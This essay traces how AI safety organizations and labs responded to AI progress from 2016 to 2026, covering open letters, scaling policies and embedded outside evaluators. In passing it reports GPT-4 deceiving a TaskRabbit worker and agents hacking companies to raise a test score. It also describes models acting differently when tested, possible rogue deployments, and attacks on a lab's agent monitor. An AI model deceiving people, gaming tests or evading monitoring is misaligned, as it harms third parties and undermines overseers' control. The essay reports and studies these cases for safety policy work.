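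In January 2017, FLI gathered leaders from universities and companies at Asilomar, California, to see whether they shared a vision for AI. Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts that the organizers had compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology and tried to distill it into principles. The resulting *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) went further than the 2015 letter. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and AI systems that could improve themselves should be subject to "strict safety and control measures". But the principles did not name an authority to check compliance or a test that systems had to pass.

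Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out eight days after the release of GPT-4. It quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with care and resources to match its importance, and said this was not happening. It also quoted an OpenAI essay from the month before, which had suggested that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had come.

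"Pause Giant AI Experiments" called for a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer. If developers did not agree quickly, governments should impose one. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, while policymakers would set up regulators, track large concentrations of computing power and make developers liable for harm.

Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify the pause or define "more powerful than GPT-4". FLI published detailed policy recommendations three weeks after the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work the letter cited had concerns about it. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and in July Musk announced his own AI company.

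By October 2025 FLI was seeking support far beyond AI research. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch of the superintelligence statement, whose signatories also included evangelical leaders, an AI adviser to the pope and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. That is a fair reading if scientists can reach the required consensus within a few years, but otherwise the proposal amounts to a ban.

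FLI published a poll alongside the statement. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Tegmark claimed, based on the second figure, that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't support that, because the 95% could include people who were undecided, or who disliked the lack of regulation but still wanted superintelligence soon. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for the statement, and is still a clear majority.

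FLI has since become more directly involved in politics. In February 2026, it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. In March, Florida Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on a form for reporting harms from AI companion apps.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. None of the three signed the pause letter or the superintelligence statement. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives the text, which calls for making "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*,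 noted that nobody representing Meta had signed.

A short preamble explained the purpose by saying that people can find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The organizers hoped to make it possible for serious people to talk about extinction without seeming eccentric. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*.

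The sentence did not commit its signatories to anything, which is probably why the heads of competing companies could all sign it. It still helped people who wanted governments to act, because officials could now cite the developers themselves. That November the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than 20 other countries acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. MIRI, surprised by how receptive people were, began its campaign for an international halt.

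Karnofsky had feared that publicity would turn AI researchers against the subject, but by 2023 some of the most eminent researchers were leading the publicity. Hinton and Bengio had signed the mild letter of 2015, so eight years of quiet persuasion may have made it easier for them to speak up. But LeCun had also signed it, and he became one of the best-known skeptics of extinction risk.

### FHI's governance research and GovAI

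The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) took a quieter approach, developing ideas and advising decision-makers in person. In mid-2017 its researchers were studying how geopolitics and government institutions would affect the development of advanced AI. Nick Bostrom was advising "key actors in AI policy" and had spoken to the heads of leading Chinese technology companies. Miles Brundage had started a paper on how to make safety agreements verifiable and enforceable. The pause proposed in FLI's letter six years later would need such agreements. But few people did this kind of work, and an FHI researcher's review of AI safety funding had found that it was growing slowly.

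In 2018 Allan Dafoe, who led the governance team, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* to define the field and attract people to it. He divided the subject into the technical landscape (what AI could do and how fast it might advance); the politics of AI among governments, companies and the public; and what ideal governance would look like. Most of his questions were for scholars with years to answer them.

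The governance papers mentioned in the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement concerned very different time frames. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), led by Brundage, examined threats that could appear within about five years. *The Windfall Clause* (2020) proposed that AI companies promise to share any extraordinarily large profits, a promise that would matter only if one of them came to earn a sizable fraction of the world's income. A 2021 study by Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons in the Baruch Plan, a failed 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. That study probably seemed remote when it came out, but it is highly relevant now that AI developers are asking for an international agreement.

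Dafoe's team left Oxford in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The move fitted FHI's usual practice. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse, where researchers nurtured a neglected topic until it was established enough to survive elsewhere.

GovAI later did more work that governments could use immediately. In July 2023, four months after GPT-4, its researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation* with co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other organizations. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards for the most capable models, requirements for developers to register and report on them, and powers to enforce compliance. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before release and let outsiders examine it. GovAI had become much like the institutions Karnofsky had hoped for in 2016, but the proposal appeared after the period of greatest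 political openness had begun.

### Why FHI's closure was not a response to timelines

FHI closed in April 2024, during the rush to regulate AI, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. That decision followed the hiring and fundraising freeze of 2020. Advances in AI do not explain the closure. In 2017 the institute was in good financial health and wanted to grow, and it planned to use any additional money for research on machine learning, AI safety and AI strategy.

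Shorter timelines would have been a reason to keep FHI open. When the faculty made its final decision, governments were looking for people who had thought about AI risk for years, and FHI had more of them than almost any other university group. Nothing suggests the faculty thought AI had made the work obsolete or too urgent for a university.

The institute's staff may be partly responsible for the closure. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, FHI's final report acknowledges that more attention to university politics and better relations with the faculty might have prevented it. Other organizations can learn from this how to choose and manage a host institution, but that lesson doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives.

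### The organized opposition of 2024 and 2025

In his March 2025 review, Berger wrote that there had been less political appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. The US Senate's much-discussed AI forums of 2023 had not led to meaningful legislation, and a vocal, well-organized lobby against safety regulation had appeared on a scale he said he had not predicted.

The biggest defeat came in September 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bill, which the state legislature had passed in August, would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and required developers to assess the risks of their largest models before deploying them. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model used in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

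In February 2025 France hosted the successor to the Bletchley summit. Its title replaced "safety" with "action", and safety was a minor topic. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and a British spokesperson complained that the declaration did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

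These setbacks can seem to confirm Karnofsky's 2016 warning, and Berger partly agrees. He wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped in ways they could have avoided. The original version of SB 1047 had mobilized some thoughtful and influential opponents, and he thought the opposition of open-source advocates, who want developers to be free to share their models, had been damaging.

But Berger also gave reasons for the opposition that have little to do with publicity. Companies and governments had much more money and strategic advantage at stake in AI than before, and AI had not yet caused any large public harm. Better-worded warnings would not have changed either fact. The economic stakes also increase as AI improves, so a safety movement that waits until AI is obviously powerful will face richer opponents than one that starts early. Karnofsky's essay did not consider this disadvantage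 of waiting.

### The turn of 2026

Public harm, which had been missing until then, began to appear on a small scale in 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change in mood to three disclosures. In April, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws in widely used software that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, it reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and it became the first leading developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked at least one other company, in each case to get a better test score.

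A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, explaining that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to do so alone.

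In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a rough count of first-day signatures. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047 and later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, signed it as an OpenAI employee. He said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

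Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was far too soft. He objected in particular to the phrase "emerging risks", because a casual reader could take it to mean the latest security incidents, while many signatories had the replacement of humanity in mind. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but defended it as a deliberate choice that let people with very different fears sign the same request. Like FLI and the Center for AI Safety in 2023, the letter's organizers had to choose between asking for more and getting more powerful people to sign. They compromised by making a specific request that did not require anyone to slow down right away.

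The obstacles to a slowdown are still large. Axios estimated that about 40% of the US stock market depends on expectations about AI, and American companies and officials fear that China would take the lead. One signatory from OpenAI also mentioned antitrust law, which can prevent competitors from agreeing among themselves to hold back. This gives the companies a practical reason to want the government involved. Altman told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped with the wording of the letter.

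### Whether earlier publicity would have helped

People who think the safety organizations should have gone public sooner can point out that experts supported them early. By the end of 2015, the heads of several major AI laboratories had signed FLI's letter, so there was less reason to keep waiting. The AI industry was also much smaller then and had less money for lobbying. Legislators usually need years to understand a new subject, and if they had started in 2016, they might have been ready to act when ChatGPT made the subject urgent. Instead, advocates had to introduce the risks and propose laws against them in the same few months of 2023, and by the following year they faced organized opposition.

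On the other hand, campaigners had nothing to show people in 2016. Musk and Hawking were already warning about AI in the newspapers, and no law followed. ChatGPT seems to have changed that because people could try it themselves, which no earlier campaign could have offered. An early law might also have regulated the wrong technology, since many researchers expected advanced AI to be an agent trained by trial and error. Experts who signed a request for research in 2015 might well have refused to sign a demand for regulation.

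Publicity could attract people to AI as well as warn them about it. Musk responded to the warnings of 2015 by funding safety research and then, in December, by helping to found OpenAI. More publicity might have produced more safety research, more competing AI labs, or both.

There was therefore a reasonably good case for waiting to launch a mass campaign, at least until 2019 or 2020, when there were language models to show people. It is a much weaker excuse for not preparing, since someone could have worked out without any publicity how to verify a pause in training, which computers a regulator would need to monitor, and what a first law should require. Brundage and a few others at FHI had begun work on such questions by 2017, but they were too few. In March 2023 FLI called for a verifiable pause without explaining how to verify one, and in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of AI companies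 were still asking the government to help develop the tools.

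## Testing models and promising to stop at danger signs

While some organizations campaigned for laws, others backed a plan that developers could start without a legal requirement. A developer would test each new model for specific dangerous abilities and promise beforehand to add safeguards or stop if it found them. After 2022, this plan replaced much of the long preparation that safety organizations had expected to have time for.

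### How a conditional commitment works

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) dates from when METR was still part of ARC, and it describes the plan in its general form. In a responsible scaling policy, or RSP, a developer specifies what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to go further. One of METR's examples is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer would take these steps:

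1. Name the dangerous capability. Here, the model could guide a would-be terrorist through the necessary biology.
2. Build a test for it, known as a dangerous-capability evaluation. The developer might compare how far people get with and without the model.
3. Set a threshold, low enough that the test gives a warning before the danger is real.
4. Attach a response. The developer must be able to stop users from getting this help, or else keep the model from everyone, including its own staff. It must also be able to stop anyone from stealing the model, or else build no more models like it until its security improves.
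5. Have someone check that the developer ran the tests and kept its promises.

Someone who expected dangerous AI in 2027 and someone who expected it in 2060 could both support a promise to stop at danger signs, because the trigger was a capability and they disagreed only about when a model would reach it. METR made a similar argument about people who disagreed on the size of the risk. Those who wanted a moratorium would get a halt if tests found danger, and those who thought it was too early to worry could continue until then.

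The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that the campaign for an immediate pause lacked a coherent policy, while responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were a concrete first step. Other readers worried that companies would offer RSPs in place of regulation. In October 2023 METR edited its statement to say that it did not intend RSPs to replace regulation and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

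METR also recognized that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested an exception for a developer that considered its rivals unacceptably dangerous and had tried every other way to stop them. That developer could continue but would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own work was no longer safe.

### How ARC's testers became METR

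ARC's testing team had already tried this kind of evaluation on GPT-4 and Claude. METR's *Research* lists a post about that work dated 17 March 2023, three days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The team tested whether the models could acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with new obstacles, an ability it called autonomous replication and adaptation. The testers feared that a system with this ability might be impractical to shut down.

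For *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents from language models and gave them 12 tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest ones. In an earlier trial, GPT-4 had persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The story drew more attention than the testers had expected.

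The experiments also showed that failing a task proves little about what a model could do. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released completed three more tasks than an earlier version had, although OpenAI had not trained it for them. The testers could not retrain the models, and they thought better software around a model would make it more capable. They therefore concluded only that casual users were very unlikely to get these models close to the danger level.

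The team left ARC and took the name METR in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*. It went on to test models before release, advise companies on their policies and review their risk assessments. METR's staff warned people not to assume that it oversaw the companies or could raise the alarm. It did its early work with developers under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

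### Anthropic's first policy and those that followed

Anthropic (2023) published the first RSP on 19 September 2023 and thanked ARC's testers in it. The policy defined AI safety levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2, Anthropic's best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet appear to pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to autonomous replication.

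Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to do so. It would not accept the excuse that other companies' models were just as dangerous. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

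Testing takes time, and a model might become dangerous between tests, so Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. It aimed for the tests to give a warning while a model still had only a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

The policy did not depend on a forecast, but its sixfold margin in effective compute runs out sooner when AI improves faster. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, as the forecasts of 2020 assumed, the margin lasts about 17 months. At the 10.7-fold growth that Epoch AI later measured, it lasts nine months. A safeguard that takes a year to build would be ready in time only at the slower rate.

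OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar policies, and by February 2025 METR's list of companies with published policies also included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, but the laws mostly let each developer decide what would make it stop.

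### The wider plan of 2024

Conditional commitments were meant to buy time, and somebody still had to use that time to make AI safe. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, describes the plan as its author understood it in mid-2024. The author calls METR's 2023 statement "our original RSP blog post", so he or she evidently helped to write it. The plan had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly through RSPs and agreed red lines. A less attractive way was for one developer to get many months ahead and spend its lead on safety.
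2. Build AI that could double or triple the productivity of researchers, and keep it under control well enough to get useful work from it.
3. Turn that work into technical and political solutions for much stronger AI.

The second step resembled the plan of OpenAI's Superalignment team. The third got the least attention, and many people hoped to improvise it. The plan relied on these assumptions:

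- Nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but there might be enough political will for commitments that would allow a pause once the danger was plain.
- Researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help.
- They could get a lot of useful work out of fairly weak AI systems, even with methods that would fail on stronger ones.
- They could describe the remaining problems precisely enough for AI systems that were reliable only on tasks with easily checked answers.

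People who followed the plan put much of their effort into Anthropic, evaluations and experimental safety research. A reader objected that the plan belonged to the people around Constellation, a shared research center where METR and others work, and that much of the field had different plans. The objection is fair, since MIRI had already given up on technical solutions by then and was campaigning for a halt.

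### How the plan fared

In early 2026, *Have we already lost?* expressed doubt that voluntary commitments by individual companies would hold. OpenAI's and DeepMind's policies were the next best after Anthropic's but substantially less strict. Many other companies never mentioned withdrawing a model from use, and xAI had plausibly broken its own policy.

The tests were also harder to interpret than their designers had hoped. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended.

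Anthropic had also changed its thresholds in October 2024. It decided that reaching the level of autonomous replication it had set as a threshold a year earlier would not by itself justify ASL-3 safeguards, and would instead trigger further testing. It also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because testing every three months left too little time to test thoroughly. Both decisions may have been sensible, but Anthropic was still learning what its warning signs meant as models approached them, and faster progress left less time to learn.

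The policy led Anthropic to activate its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, including software that screens conversations for help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic took this step as a precaution, without having established that its model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect that month, still contained the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

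Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped that commitment in February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor at the same level has strong safeguards |
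| Risks from competitors | No excuse, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may count them in favor of continuing, if it explains why and its board approves |
| Judging the danger | Preset tests at set intervals | A report every three to six months that argues how large the risks are |
| Outside checks | None required | Outside reviewers, if a highly capable model is involved and the public report leaves out important evidence |

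Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Ambiguous tests had made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic had in mind for later levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable intelligence agencies. If a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

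The ambiguity of the tests does not justify the weaker promise, because Anthropic had already shown with ASL-3 that it could take precautions when unsure. The argument about competitors is stronger. METR had made much the same argument in 2023, but it wanted a developer to continue only as a last resort and to say openly that its work was no longer safe. Version 3 keeps part of that openness by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge significant risks in its reports even when it thinks other companies' models are equally dangerous. But Anthropic no longer has to try everything else first. It has not promised to wait if one competitor is close behind and careless, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Later revisions, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), keep the same structure.

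Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help. So the original policy did assume that governments and the science of testing would be ready before dangerous AI arrived, whatever year that was. AI progressed faster than either. The time horizons METR measured kept growing exponentially, and *Have we already lost?* could not rule out that AI would do nearly all coding by 2028.

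The same author worried that the safety community had become too dependent on Anthropic, which by 2026 employed most of the community's talent. If Anthropic was wrong about an important question, or let profit sway its judgment, few people elsewhere could make up for it. Some readers called this exaggerated, especially for policy and public opinion. One conceded it was plausible for technical work, and another pointed out that many worrying behaviors don't appear in the small models that outsiders can study.

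### Reasons not to give up on it

The third part of *Have we already lost?* answers no. Faster progress had made the risks concrete, and people tend to be more reasonable about a danger they can see. In 2024 most demonstrations of the risks were academic exercises, but by April 2026 people could point to Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased model, and the security flaws it had found. The American public was skeptical of AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. The government institutes and company safety teams of 2024 had mostly survived.

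Anthropic's success also made it more plausible that the company could gain a lead of six months to a year and use it for safety work. In 2024 few people expected it to keep up with richer rivals, let alone pull ahead. By 2026 its best models were competitive with OpenAI's. Under version 3, a clear lead is one of the two conditions under which Anthropic still promises to delay.

The author was also encouraged that improvised alignment methods had worked on stronger models than some people expected. Models rarely misbehaved in secret without prompting, and nobody had seen one deliberately sabotage a company's work. A reader replied that one would expect to see the same thing even if models began to scheme later. The reader thought evidence of models scheming at Anthropic might even have helped, because it would have been the most convincing argument yet for slowing down.

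In May, METR published a report on the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's June progress report, the May report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

METR could reach that conclusion only because the companies let it study unreleased models and how staff used them. Outside testers had usually been given access to a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this is too late. A model can do harm inside a company long before it is released to the public. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't test by talking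 to the model. Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently.

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had started. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and internal tools, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove certain kinds of information. These include customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a Ukrainian news report on the agreement (Sizov, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a deletion was justified.

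METR had already shown that it was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic then agreed to revise the report.

The next disagreement concerned the threshold for a "highly capable" model, which version 3 defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe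 from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR also made its own estimate. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

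AI's contribution is a factor of 1.7 or 1.8 if the total is 2, depending on how one divides the credit, and about 2.5 if the total is 3. The threshold also uses an earlier baseline than METR did. Two well-informed groups with access to the same data therefore could not be certain whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But even the central estimate is close to the research productivity that the 2024 plan depended on reaching, and by then the plan's first step should have gained time to use it.

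Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and said it wanted to withhold anything that could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it will apply to almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up AI research.

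### OpenAI's more limited version

In September, Altman also promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. Apollo insisted on the right to tell the public about the limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

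NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program looked much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the program fell short, and hoped that the pilot would lead to something closer to the original pledge. Even short visits can be useful. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses.

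### Whether evaluators can act as a check

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares Constellation's offices with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of the people involved.

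METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence of its independence. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to pay for them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors work for an agency that can order a bank to change what it is doing, whereas METR can only publish its view that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, and Anthropic decides how to respond.

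## What made organizations change course, and how long they took

Signs that advanced AI may arrive early, such as an evaluator's warning, have no effect unless organizations act on them. Six of the organizations that planned for advanced AI have changed course at least ten times since 2016. Some acted within weeks of stating a new belief, and others took years.

Each lag in the table starts at the first public statement of the belief behind the change. C marks a date from a document written at the time, and R marks a date that someone recalled later.

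| Change | Signal cited | Belief stated | Work or spending changed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority | Discussions with three AI researchers | 2016 (C) | 2016 (C) | Months |
| MIRI starts new research | AlphaGo, more money and talent, signs of profit | April 2017 (C) | 2017 (C) | Months |
| OpenAI seeks investors | Its own systems kept improving with more computation | Early 2017 (R) or April 2018 (C) | March 2019 (C) | Two years (R) or 11 months (C) |
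| MIRI gives up that research | Disappointing results | December 2019 (C) | By December 2020 (C) | About a year |
| Open Philanthropy spends much faster | New capabilities, coding agents, company revenue | August 2022 (C, one employee) | 2025 (C) | Two to three years |
| MIRI turns to policy | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, public and expert reaction | 2023 (C) | 2023 (C) | Months |
| FLI calls for a pause | GPT-4 and a lack of careful planning | March 2023 (C) | March 2023 (C) | None |
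| 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI | Public forecasts, views inside AI companies | Between 2020 and 2025 (R) | March 2025 (C) | Up to five years |
| OpenAI pauses some training | Its models broke out of tests | July 2026 (C) | August 2026 (C) | Weeks |
| Anthropic admits outside evaluators | Faster AI progress since the summer | September 2026 (C) | October 2026 (C) | Weeks |

CHAI, ARC and Redwood Research also moved some of their work, but project by project, so there is no clear date from which to measure how long they took. METR worked on language models from the start and had no older plan to revise.

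### Which signals moved them

Demonstrations of AI capabilities contributed to seven of the ten changes. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky warned against waiting for certainty. The organizations that responded to AlphaGo and GPT-4 acted without being certain.

Formal forecasts had less influence, and only 80,000 Hours cited them as a main reason. MIRI changed course in 2020 because its own research had failed, and disappointing first projects had a similar effect at ARC and Redwood. MIRI knew what to stop doing but not what to do instead, and it took more than two years to settle on a new plan. The public reaction of 2023 then persuaded MIRI that an international halt, which it had considered nearly hopeless, was worth attempting.

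AI companies' revenue was an early signal that few people used. In April 2017 MIRI already saw "much clearer external signs of profitability" at groups working toward AGI, nine years before Coefficient Giving cited revenue as a reason for urgency. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters still underestimated revenue growth in their predictions for 2025, though they were about right on benchmarks. They also overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

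### How far to trust the lags

Ten changes at six organizations are too few to establish a pattern, and the lags depend on when each organization chose to speak publicly. FLI announced its belief and its new demand in the same letter, so its lag is zero even if its staff had been worried for months. Open Philanthropy looks slow partly because its employees published forecasts as individuals. Its lag is two to three years if measured from Cotra's revision in 2022, but zero if measured from the 2026 announcement in which the head of AI grantmaking explained that her timelines had shortened, because spending had doubled the year before. The table also leaves out the time people took to reach a belief, such as the nine years between Karnofsky hearing MIRI's arguments and making AI a priority.

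The organizations gave these reasons themselves, and other causes could have produced some of the same changes. MIRI (2017) linked its new research directions to its changed view of the strategic landscape, but it had been interested since 2015 in running several research programs once it could support a larger team. It raised $2.29 million in 2016, up from $1.58 million the year before, so it might have branched out even if its timelines had not changed.

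Comparing organizations that changed and survived can also make changing look wiser than it was. FHI is missing from the comparison because it closed for unrelated reasons, although in 2017 its staff's median forecast for AGI was already 2034. CHAI mostly kept to its original program, and it may have made the better decision if language models turn out to be a poor foundation for safe AI.

### What AI researchers expected

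The surveys of AI researchers led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, were publicly available. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey ran in May and June 2016, weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

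Some respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within certain numbers of years. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The survey's median date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. A smaller group answered a similar question about when machines could do every occupation.

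AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with very similar questions. It asked respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

| Survey | Replies | 10% chance, every task | 50% chance, every task | 50% chance, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
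| 2016 | 352 of 1,634 people contacted | 2025 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778, from six publication venues instead of two | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The median forecast moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, a period in which GPT-2 and GPT-3 were released. A separate survey from late 2019, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also gave a median of 2060, although AI Impacts cautions that much of it is hard to compare because it was worded differently. The 2022 survey closed in early August, before ChatGPT was released, and the median moved 13 years closer over the next fourteen months.

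An organization that waited for researchers to change their minds would not have seen the new figure until January 2024, when *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reported it. By then MIRI had turned to policy and FLI had called for a pause. The dates to which researchers gave a 10% chance were a better guide for planning. In the 2016 survey that date was 2025, which was soon enough to justify some early preparation.

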